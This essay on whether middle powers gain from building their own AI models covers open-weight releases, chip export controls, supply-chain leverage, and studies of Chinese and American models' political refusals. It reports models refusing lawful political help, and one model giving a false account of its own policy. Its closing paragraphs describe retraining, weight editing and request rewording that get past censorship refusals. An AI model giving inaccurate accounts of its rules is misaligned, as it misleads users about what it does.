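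Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, attributes the early closures to money. Alibaba wants its cloud business to reach $100 billion in revenue within five years, and it can charge more easily for a model that customers can't download. The August release, covered by The Decoder, was the first time Alibaba had opened a model of its top "Max" class. Even then, the company reserved some features for the paid version, such as the ability to read images, according to the Qwen team's download page.

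Three months later Alibaba closed its flagship again. Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* connects the release with new security measures, after a series of incidents raised concern about open-weight models and hacking. China's draft export rules, from October, would also require a licence for a model of this size. But Alibaba had begun closing its best models a year before that draft, so commercial reasons alone were evidently enough.

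Qwen4-Max is closed, but it costs a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*. Customers who only want cheap answers are therefore better off than before, while those who want to modify the model, or to be sure of keeping it, are worse off. TecAdmin notes that Alibaba has given no sizes, licence or date for the smaller open versions.

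Other developers still publish their models but reduce their hacking abilities first, as Tencent did with Hy4 and Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu instead carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3's weights in August. Ding and Anderson quote Xiaojian Li, the founder of an AI safety company, who considers removing attack material from the training data a good but imperfect compromise. The new models are also better at defence, so security teams may gain overall. But the models are now less useful to professionals who test a client's defences by attacking them.

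Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply of open models but isn't doing so. That seems right, since in early December the best open-weight model was still Chinese and only weeks old, and no official had told developers to stop publishing.

### Where people use Chinese models

DeepSeek's market share is highest in China, at 89 per cent. Microsoft estimates that people in Africa use it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Its chatbot is free and doesn't require a credit card, which many people in poor countries don't have. Huawei and other Chinese companies have also promoted it in Africa through partnerships with telecom operators. Uptake has been low in North America, Europe, Israel and South Korea, where people already have services that suit them. DeepSeek has therefore widened access most where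 American companies had not met people's needs.

If Chinese models had widened access on a large scale, one might expect poor countries to be catching up in overall use. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI tool in a given period:

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
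| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The divide has widened again in percentage points, according to the latest figures, from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). In relative terms, though, poor countries are neither catching up nor falling much further behind, because use grew by about 26 per cent in the North over these periods and by about 24 per cent in the South. They might have fallen further behind without DeepSeek, but we can't tell from the data.

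AI use also has little to do with where the builders are. The United Arab Emirates leads with 70.1 per cent and Singapore follows with 64.3, and neither has a frontier developer. The United States is 21st with 33 per cent.

South Korea's share rose from 25.9 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 per cent a year later, one of the steepest increases anywhere. Microsoft credits government policy, a craze for AI-generated cartoon portraits and OpenAI's models having become good at Korean, which it says mattered most for practical work. On questions from the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so it has an interest in this explanation. Still, the increase began before South Korea's national models existed, so they can't have started it.

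These figures are rough. According to the *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft starts with the share of its own desktop users who visit AI tools, then adjusts for how many people have such a computer and how much they use phones instead. The estimate is therefore weakest where few people use Microsoft products. Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* notes that it also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day, and that Chinese official statistics put use in China far above Microsoft's estimate of 16.4 per cent. If Microsoft's estimate is that far off for China, it could also be far off for Cuba.

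Market share also doesn't measure how many people use a model. DeepSeek could have half of Cuba's users because it attracted many new ones, or because few Cubans use AI and those who do have few alternatives. Some of its popularity comes from being the default chatbot on Chinese phones. Bright Simons, of the Ghanaian think tank IMANI, says in *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* that there is no "scientifically rigorous way" to tell whether DeepSeek is pulling ahead in Africa. But Simons agrees that cost pushes Africans towards open models, including Chinese models, Meta's Llama and small African models such as InkubaLM.

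Microsoft's estimates also miss companies that download a model and build it into their own products. Download counts include these companies. Jordamøn reports that by January 2026 people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and that developers had made 113,000 variants. Downloads can exceed users, since one company's servers may fetch the same file many times. The variants are better evidence, because making one takes work. They show that developers have used their freedom to modify these models on a scale that no closed model allows.

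### Machines, connections and skills

Anyone with a phone and an internet connection can switch to a free chatbot in a few minutes, but many people lack one or both. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) attributes the divide between North and South to unequal access to electricity, the internet and basic digital skills. Chatham House gives the example of Indonesia, where gaps in skills and literacy and middling internet access limit the use of AI, despite a large digital economy and a population of more than 280 million. Another frontier developer in Seoul or Paris would not change these conditions.

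Webster estimates that the hardware an organisation needs for running the most capable open models itself can cost millions of dollars. Smaller models are far easier to run. One with 27 billion parameters, the size of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, takes up 13.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card. For a small business that wants its own copy, Alibaba's promise to release smaller open versions therefore matters more than the missing weights of its flagship. Cloud companies that would have hosted the flagship, and their customers, lose more from the missing weights.

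The refusal calculation changes when some people can't switch suppliers. Suppose again that the main supplier has a 10 per cent chance of refusing a country each year, and that each alternative supplier decides independently and has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to supply it.

| Alternative suppliers | Users able to switch | Average user's chance of losing access |
|---|---|---|
| One | All | 10% × (1 − 0.9) = 1% |
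| One | 30% | 10% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.3) = 7.3% |
| Two | 30% | 10% × (1 − 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 7.0% |
| One | 60% | 10% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.6) = 4.6% |

When only 30 per cent of users can switch, adding a second alternative supplier lowers the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point, while raising that share to 60 per cent lowers it by almost three points. These numbers are invented, but a country where few users can switch would do better to spend money on connections, training and local hosting than to help pay for another model.

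### One open developer or several national ones

If five countries, each with 50 million people, build their own frontier models and offer them only to their own citizens, 250 million people gain another supplier and everyone else gains nothing. If one developer instead publishes the weights of an equally good model, any cloud company in the world can host it and sell access. The hosts have to compete on price because they all sell the same model. They also supply the machines, so the developer doesn't need enough chips to serve the world.

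How much a new builder helps people in other countries depends more on whether it publishes its weights than on which country it comes from. South Korea's free AI services, for example, may do a lot for Koreans, but they won't help anyone in Vietnam. Korean models with published weights could help people there, especially the models that anyone may use commercially.

But companies that give away their models' weights can stop doing so. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, argues that they probably will. Frontier models cost more and more to develop, and a company that gives its weights away finds it hard to earn the money back. Companies may also withhold weights for safety reasons. Meta kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private partly because the model had crossed the company's internal safety thresholds.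 The essay also argues that countries can't rely on Chinese models in fields such as defence, because a developer could hide harmful behaviour in the weights and nobody yet has a reliable way to detect it.

If every developer stopped publishing open-weight models today, however, existing copies would keep working and lose their value gradually. A user who is now four to eight months behind the frontier would be 16 to 20 months behind in a year. That would leave time to react, though probably not enough to build a frontier developer from nothing.

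DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Tencent and Alibaba make separate commercial decisions, so one can close its models while others stay open, as happened in November. But Beijing could stop all five at once from releasing open models. An open-weight developer under another government would therefore protect users better than a sixth Chinese one. Candidates include the members of a coalition Shivam describes, which Nvidia formed in March 2026 with Mistral, India's Sarvam and other companies to develop open frontier models. Nvidia has a lasting reason to support open models because it sells the chips that run them. *Against Comparative Advantage* expects this support to have a limit, since Nvidia's biggest customers include companies that sell closed models.

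The essay proposes that middle powers build national laboratories to try to improve on the best open-weight models, rather than compete with the best American ones, as a fallback for times when they can't use the best models. This is more realistic than matching OpenAI, but it's still hard. Motif 3, the best Korean model in August 2026, scored 47.4 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Qwen3.8-Max scored 58. Motif also restricts commercial use.

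If a national laboratory published a model as good as Alibaba's under a permissive licence, it would do more for access around the world than several closed national models. But foreigners would get much of the benefit without paying for it, so the government would need to convince its taxpayers that they also gain from having the model built at home.

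## Whether a home-built model reduces dependence

A country that runs a model on its own machines has little reason to fear that a foreign government will switch it off, whether the country built the model or downloaded a foreign one. Downloading costs far less. Building at home adds the ability to make the next model, but that takes a continuing supply of chips. American companies design most of those chips, and the US government decides who may buy them.

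### Dependence, layer by layer

A country depends on another party if that party can cause a loss that the country can't quickly recover from. Importing a lot doesn't by itself create dependence. A ministry that buys all its paper abroad, for example, can find another supplier within a week. But if its benefits system works only with one closed American model, replacing that model may take months, and payments could stop in the meantime.

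An AI service has several layers, each with its own suppliers. Factories use specialised machines to make chips, data centres house the chips, base models run on them, and applications turn a base model into something a nurse or a tax inspector can use.

| Layer | Leading suppliers | What a cut-off would stop | When users would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | New chip factories, and maintenance in existing ones | After a year or more |
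| AI chips | Nvidia (US), with TSMC (Taiwan) as manufacturer | Expansion and replacement | Over months or years |
| Data centres and cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle (US) | Everything the customer runs there | Within hours or days |
| Closed base models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (US) | The whole service | Within hours |
| Downloaded base models | Meta (US), Mistral (France), Alibaba (China) | Later versions | Gradually |
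| Applications | Many software companies | One task | At once, but substitutes often exist |

The fastest of these cut-offs determines how exposed a service is. A home-built model that runs on Amazon's cloud can be cut off as quickly as Claude was in June 2026, because an order to Amazon would be enough.

### Where national projects get their parts

Nvidia's 45 per cent share of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index is part of a wider reliance on American companies. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all the projects have a known American partner. The share with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 per cent since April. Governments may be becoming more independent, or newer projects may only have published less about their suppliers.

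Of the 25 model projects that name their base model, 14 use Meta's Llama. Models from Mistral, Google and Alibaba are the next most common. Existing copies of Llama will keep working, but Meta kept the weights of its newer model, Muse Spark, private, so the projects that use Llama may have to change base models to stay current.

Training a model from scratch removes the need for a foreign base model, but not for foreign chips. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 from scratch but still relied on Nvidia chips. CNAS makes a similar point about national data centres, which it says only shift a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

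Some critics think chip sellers encourage countries to build their own models. ICTworks, a site about technology in international development, calls Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the loudest advocate of sovereign AI, and describes his advocacy as a sales channel rather than a conspiracy. In February 2024 Huang told a summit in Dubai that "every country needs sovereign AI" and told the United Arab Emirates' AI minister that a national language model was neither very costly nor very hard to make. He has since repeated the message in Japan, Denmark, South Korea and elsewhere.

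Both sides of this debate have interests, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong. Leicht wrote "Import Imperatives" to accompany a report on how the United States could promote AI exports to its allies. Nvidia earns money when a government buys chips, whether or not they make the country safer, and most new national projects involve buying hardware. A government can guard against bad advice by asking which cut-off a purchase would protect it from.

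### What moving to another layer is worth

The "only" in CNAS's conclusion is too dismissive, because a chip embargo takes effect much more slowly than an order to switch off a closed model.

Suppose an embargo stops all deliveries of AI chips to a country that already has a cluster, and 10 per cent of its chips fail each year. After three years, 73 per cent would still work. The country could also keep training better models. If it still had access to improved methods, and these kept making each operation 2.8 times as effective each year, its effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year (0.9 × 2.8). The leaders' effective compute might grow elevenfold a year, so the country would fall further behind. But it would have several years to negotiate, find other chips or wait for a friendlier US government.

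By the definition above, that greatly reduces dependence, even though the supplier hasn't changed. But a comparison of four arrangements shows that most of the reduction comes from owning the machines.

| Arrangement | If the model's owner has to stop serving the country | If the cloud company has to stop | If new chips stop arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed American model | Service ends | Service ends if it runs there | Little direct effect |
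| Home-built model on an American cloud | No foreign owner | Service ends until it moves | Little direct effect |
| Downloaded foreign model on own machines | Keeps running, no new versions | No effect | Keeps running, can't expand |
| Home-built model on own machines | No foreign owner | No effect | Keeps running, next model suffers |

If foreign developers stop publishing models, a country in the third row would struggle to replace the one it uses, while a country in the fourth row could still build a successor. But building it would take many more chips than running the existing service does. If the same foreign government restricted both models and chips, the country in the fourth row could continue only with the chips it had already bought.

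Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries can gain control over inference, deployment and data, but can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

### American control over chips

American export rules cover advanced AI chips made in the United States or made abroad with American technology. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), suppliers until recently needed a licence to send such chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China and a few similar countries, wherever those companies operated.

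A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the requirements also apply to the United Arab Emirates, one of the two biggest spenders on sovereign AI, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved organisations.

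In the first five countries, a recipient headquartered in the United States needs no licence as long as the supplier reports its shipments every month. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than the Brazilian government can. This pushes Brazil towards renting from an American cloud provider, and the US government could cut off that access much faster than it could degrade a national cluster.

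The rule still applies after chips are delivered. A data centre anywhere in the world may need a licence to give companies from China, or a few other countries such as Russia and Iran, access to more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run needs. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to get a licence.

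So the United States keeps some control over a chip after it is delivered. But this part of the rule doesn't affect a Dutch ministry that runs a Dutch model for Dutch civil servants. If an owner broke the rule, the United States could impose penalties and refuse to sell it more chips, but the machines it already had would keep working.

As with the June order, the Commerce Department may have exceeded its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to advise companies that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and that Congress has not passed the remote-access bill the department supported.

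Designing chips at home doesn't avoid the controls. Under the November rule, a factory needs a licence to deliver certain advanced chips if their designer lacks American approval or authorisation. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in Israel, who can't use the easier of those two routes.

Congress may soon tighten the rules again. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. One would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a way of tracking their location or monitoring inventory. Nvidia has already said that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must install its tracking software. A government that buys a chip with tracking accepts a continuing connection to the seller, although locating a chip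 is different from disabling it.

American policy also changes too often for a country to plan around it. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it 18 months later while adding new restrictions. Licences don't guarantee deliveries either. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Nvidia has since stopped selling its H200 chips to China.

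### Leverage over the United States

American AI companies depend on other countries too. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. Taiwan's TSMC uses these machines to make chips for Nvidia. South Korea is a leading supplier of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors fast enough to keep them running, and Japan supplies materials and production equipment. Matan Chorev of the research organisation RAND expects the United States and China to keep needing such inputs from abroad, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*.

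This leverage would work slowly. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that Chinese chip factories would produce fewer working chips within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining their machines. If the same were true of factories in Taiwan, a Dutch boycott would take about a year to hurt Nvidia. By contrast, the public version of Claude that Washington restricted in June returned after 19 days. A threat to ASML's customers might therefore deter a lasting embargo, but it would do little against a sudden shutdown.

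It would also be expensive. ASML's finance chief estimated that a full ban on servicing machines in China would cost the company 14 to 15 per cent of its revenue. Stopping sales to TSMC and other major customers would presumably cost more.

The United States already has some control over ASML. The Match Act, one of the three bills before Congress, would have the United States negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking equipment to China and then impose its own controls on foreign companies. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. The Dutch government calls such control from abroad unacceptable. The act wouldn't let the United States force ASML to sell to anyone, but the United States could respond to a boycott by withholding the American technology in ASML's machines.

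Taiwan perhaps has the strongest position but the least freedom to use it, because it relies on American support against China. Countries such as Spain or Brazil control no comparable chokepoint and would need allies that control one. The United States could also retaliate outside AI. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* lists tariffs and reduced intelligence sharing among the likely American responses to a joint frontier project, and a home-built model would not protect a country from either.

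A country can also lose leverage when a foreign company buys one of its AI firms. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes Britain's failure to keep DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss. It recommends that countries specialise in one or two parts of the supply chain and adopt powers to block foreign takeovers.

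### Importing and adopting

The European Council on Foreign Relations considers it more secure for a country to build its own model than to rely on a special relationship with either superpower, though it accepts that a single middle power probably couldn't afford to. In *Capability club*, it notes that the United States has used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions even from Britain.

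Leicht's case for imports starts from the premise that second-best AI may not be good enough. If competitors and attackers have better models, small differences could decide which companies survive and which networks hold. Leicht then separates three risks to an importer:

- **Higher prices or worse terms.** Competition is the remedy, so importers should make it easy to exchange one model for another in their software.
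- **Reduced supply.** A supplier short of chips might keep its computing for training or for customers at home. Importers can spread their purchases among data centres in several countries and build some of their own.
- **A complete cut-off.** Leicht recommends secure domestic data centres for national security work and a fallback developer, such as Mistral, that several European allies would keep going together.

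Only the last of these calls for a home-built or downloaded model. A government worried about prices would do better to avoid relying on a single supplier, and a government worried about shortages needs chips.

In February 2026, Leicht described a cut-off as a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. The US government cut off access four months later, then lifted the restrictions. The episode was brief, but it suggests that governments may restrict access more readily than Leicht assumed. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy. A treaty between governments would offer more protection than a contract with Anthropic, but the government that signed it could also suspend it. The closest example of what Leicht wants, the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, had already stalled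 by February.

Leicht thinks national champions carry their own risk because they fail slowly. A government that has put a few hundred million into one tends to give it another year, and may force schools and companies to use the champion's products. South Korea does a mild version of this by requiring its free AI services to rely mostly on Korean models. This gives Korean developers customers, but users get worse answers whenever a foreign model is better.

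Forethought, a research organisation, suggests three ways a country could make its access more secure without building a model. It could host data centres in return for guaranteed access, invest in the leading companies, or use so much AI that cutting it off would be expensive for those companies. The last may not be enough, because the decision to cut access may be made by a government, which doesn't bear the company's losses directly. Hosting wouldn't have helped in June, because the order applied to foreigners everywhere, regardless of where the machines were.

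The fast adoption that Leicht and Ball recommend also increases what a country has to lose, but it can still be worthwhile. Suppose foreign AI saves a country €10 billion a year and a cut-off would cost it €15 billion in disruption. Adoption then pays for itself if access lasts more than 18 months. The calculation changes if hospitals and ministries have let go of the people who could do the work without AI, or if the supplier can use the threat of disruption to extract concessions.

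### Buying and building together

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries share the parts of AI that need scale, such as large training runs and computing centres, but each keeps control over applications. The approach would concentrate on industrial uses, such as power grids, railways and hospitals, where a customer may care more about who controls a system than about its price.

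The most original part of the proposal is for governments in Europe, Japan and South Korea to commit part of their existing purchases to one another's AI suppliers. The suppliers could borrow against these contracts, and would also collect data from real factories and hospitals. Public authorities in the European Union buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. The EU and its members have offered up to €10 billion for AI gigafactories, which is half a per cent of one year's purchases.

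Trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers, with exceptions for security. Such favouritism also has the same drawback as protecting a national champion. Brookings tries to reduce this drawback by limiting the commitments to critical uses and letting members adapt foreign open-weight models where that is safe and cheap.

The group would also buy chips jointly and keep a reserve. Reserves are a sensible defence against an embargo, though they lose value quickly. If new chips become 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, a chip stored for two years is worth about 59 per cent of its original price.

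Brookings estimates that a credible joint effort would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, but that the likely sources could provide only tens of billions. It proposes tying each member's access to its contribution and approving major decisions by supermajority, so that no single country can block them. It uses Airbus as a model because the company had its own money, binding orders from customers and responsibility for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative, had a standards association but little capital, and never produced a competitor to the American cloud providers.

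Brookings disagrees with Leicht's plan to threaten American supplies, and thinks members should instead make their importance to American companies more visible. Even that might annoy Washington. The State Department has drafted a letter telling countries that joining Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, rules out membership of "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. Reuters, which reported on the draft, could not establish whether the department would send it.

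### When each strategy pays

Winter-Levy and co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment argue that the right strategy depends on how fast AI improves and on the frontier premium. The two variables produce four possible worlds. They call fast progress with a large premium "Chokepoint World", and the names of the other three suggest where they belong:

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
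|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | "Adopt for Advantage" | "Tiered Access" |
| **Fast progress** | "Transform or Die" | "Chokepoint World" |

In the Chokepoint World scenario, a few companies have models that nobody can easily copy. These companies have learned to prevent distillation and keep their methods secret, while export controls preserve the American lead in chips. Since Washington would probably ration these models, Winter-Levy and co-authors think the best option for some middle powers would be a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. They think such leverage would also be useful in almost every other scenario.

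If the premium is small, adopting downloaded models gives a better return than building one. The country can take its time if progress is slow, but if progress is fast it has to keep replacing its models and reorganising work around them. A large investment in one national model could then hold it back.

Negotiating imports and building a frontier model both make most sense when the premium is large. Imports also depend on the US government still being willing to sell, while building works best when progress is slow enough for a newcomer to catch up.

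Progress in late 2026 is fast, and the premium varies by task. The premium can grow even if followers stay the same number of months behind. A seven-month lag now equals about eight points on Epoch AI's index, but it would equal about 16 if progress doubled in speed. A national developer could then keep its lag at seven months, and the country's banks would still face attackers with a growing advantage.

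## Whether people would be freer

If another country could build frontier models, its government would be freer from other governments, but its citizens would be freer only if they could still choose models that their government doesn't control. Chinese models, for example, refuse most requests for help with political activity in China, and someone who has no other model can't easily tell what is missing.

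### Whose freedom, and from whom

People who argue for more builders tend to treat three freedoms as one. A state is free from other states if they can't use its need for AI to coerce it. A person is free from a foreign company if the company can't seriously harm them by changing or withdrawing its service. A person is free from their own government if it can't control what they ask, read and write with AI. These freedoms can conflict, as when a government uses its own model to watch its citizens.

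The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes two ideas of freedom in *Republicanism* (1997). In the more familiar one, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. Pettit argues that they are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them, meaning the power to interfere without having to take their interests into account. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave still has to hope that this continues, and has good reason to flatter the master.

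A foreign customer of Anthropic is in a similar but far milder position. Fable 5 has been available again since July 2026, and nobody is interfering. But the US commerce secretary can restore the licence requirement. Foreign customers had no say in the June order and can't vote in American elections. A government that relies on the model may avoid annoying Washington even if Washington never threatens it.

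Some defenders of the non-interference view, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that an unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. That was a good reply while a shutdown seemed very unlikely. Since June, the foreign customer has lacked some freedom on both views, though on Pettit's view this was already true in May.

A baker can refuse to serve someone but doesn't dominate them if there is another bakery nearby, because the refusal does them little harm. Likewise, a second AI supplier can make people freer even if they never use it, because a refusal by the first would harm them less. Pettit's idea therefore supports the case for more independent suppliers. It doesn't favour a national model as such, because the government behind that model may also have arbitrary power. Building a model doesn't add the elections, courts and free press that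 limit such power.

### What Chinese law requires of developers

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in China, including those of foreign companies. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes the main duties. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. The internet regulator audits models and can fine companies or shut them down.

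A technical standard sets pass marks for these duties. According to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by CEIAS, a Slovak institute that specialises in Asia, providers must submit 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse or answer within approved limits on at least 90 per cent of them, and may refuse at most 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Providers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. By November 2025, 611 services had registered.

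The rules also cover training data. Under the 2024 version, developers had to reject any source with more than 5 per cent "illegal or harmful" content, according to *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025). They also couldn't use information that China blocks, which ruled out Wikipedia. In a separate test of questions that a model ought to refuse, it had to refuse at least 95 per cent.

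Developers face more risk when a model answers too much than when it refuses too much. In October 2023, shares in the Chinese company iFlytek fell by nearly 10 per cent after its model produced text calling Mao Zedong narrow-minded and intolerant. The limit on wrongful refusals should counter this pressure, but CEIAS suspects that companies write the harmless test questions themselves. If so, a model could pass while refusing many innocent questions close to sensitive subjects.

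### How models answer political questions

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating them in up to 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer 10 to 60 per cent of the time, and the American models less than 3 per cent. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

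The models refused somewhat more in Chinese than in English, but the language made much less difference than the country of origin, so Chinese-language training text can't explain the whole gap. However, seven of the nine models date from 2023, and the comparison can't prove that the law caused the refusals.

In a newer experiment, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the place a request is about. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the cities and the word for the government. They gave the requests in English to four Chinese and four American models.

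| Setting of the request | Refused by Chinese models | Refused by American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86% | 23% |
| Foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| Invented place | 29% | 0.3% |

Moonshot's Kimi gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. The Chinese models refused 60 per cent of requests that involved organising people and 33 per cent of those that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of a government, so the restriction covers more than dissent. They also refused 42 per cent of requests that only criticised a government.

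When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about a foreign country shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20. This was partly because the models more often evaded requests instead of refusing outright. Evasions made up 23 per cent of the political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English, so a study that counts only refusals will miss many requests that the models avoided answering.

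The evidence that Chinese models' refusals are more political in general is much weaker. Liu and colleagues compared 58 harmful political requests with 58 equally harmful non-political ones. The difference in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for the political requests, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.24), and it disappeared when they left out two of the American models.

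In April 2026 a CEIAS researcher asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan, to see whether official Chinese framing affected the answers. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon moved on to the Communist Party's commitment to peaceful development. On the ten most sensitive topics, official framing displaced much of the content in 24 per cent of English answers and 59 per cent of Mandarin ones. DeepSeek's rate rose from 35 per cent in English to 75 in Mandarin and that of Zhipu's GLM-5 from 8 to 62, while Alibaba's Qwen stayed at about 14. The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern, because another AI model, Claude, scored the answers and the researcher asked each model each question only once per language.

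American models have political restrictions too. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from five American companies and DeepSeek, using requests sent in English from Australia. The models refused 34 per cent of requests for protest flyers and satirical poems about five countries that punish criticism of their rulers, and 14 per cent of those about five freer places. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59 per cent of requests about the restrictive countries and 16 per cent about the freer places. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 per cent and none, while xAI's Grok 4 Fast never refused. DeepSeek's two models refused 30 and 35 per cent of requests about the restrictive countries, so a model's country of origin was a poor predictor of its refusals in this test.

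The models' explanations were unreliable. Claude sometimes said that it doesn't make protest flyers about any political leader, but it made all five that the board requested about Donald Trump.

Training data may explain some of the slant in American models. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found text overlapping with Chinese state-coordinated media in 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in a large public training set, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 political questions about China in Chinese and English, and had nine people compare the answers without knowing which was which. The judges found the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time.

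The same pattern appears in other languages. Waight and colleagues tested four American models on 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, the models tended to give answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Waight and colleagues regard the governments' influence on the models as indirect and unintentional so far. *Model Audit*, their follow-up on newer models, found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 per cent of the political prompts, slightly more than DeepSeek V4 Pro's 22.5 per cent.

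### Whether retraining removes the restrictions

Further training removes many of the refusals, but its effect on the slant is harder to know. Ito and Takaguchi put 300 politically sensitive questions from a Chinese test set to 25 open-weight models. Chinese models refused or hedged 40.7 per cent of the time, Japanese models built on Alibaba's Qwen 11.7 per cent, and Meta's Llama models 5.8 per cent. If Llama's rate is what a model without Chinese restrictions would show, the Japanese models had lost about five-sixths of the excess refusals and hedges.

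This isn't a true before-and-after comparison, because the Chinese group also included models from other developers. The method searched for set phrases such as "I cannot answer", so a fluent answer that repeated Beijing's position would have counted as uncensored.

Results are mixed on whether distilled models inherit censorship. *R1dacted* (2025) collected more than 10,000 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored, and found that the censorship passed imperfectly to models distilled from it. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the American company CTGT found no inherited censorship when it distilled a newer DeepSeek model and tested the result on 152 pairs of prompts. For example, the original model's answer to a question about camps for Uyghurs was that there was no evidence they existed, while the new model's answer was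 that there was. CTGT tested only one pair of models, and the distillation was for financial reasoning, so the result may not hold for others.

Developers can also target the censorship directly. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes versions of R1 that developers made by training the model on factual answers to suppressed questions, or by editing the weights responsible for the censorship. These versions refused less and kept most of R1's reasoning ability. An ordinary user can sometimes get past a refusal without retraining the model, by rewording the request. Liu and colleagues' automated search tried up to 64 rewordings of each request and got the Chinese models to comply with about three-quarters of the English requests they had first refused.

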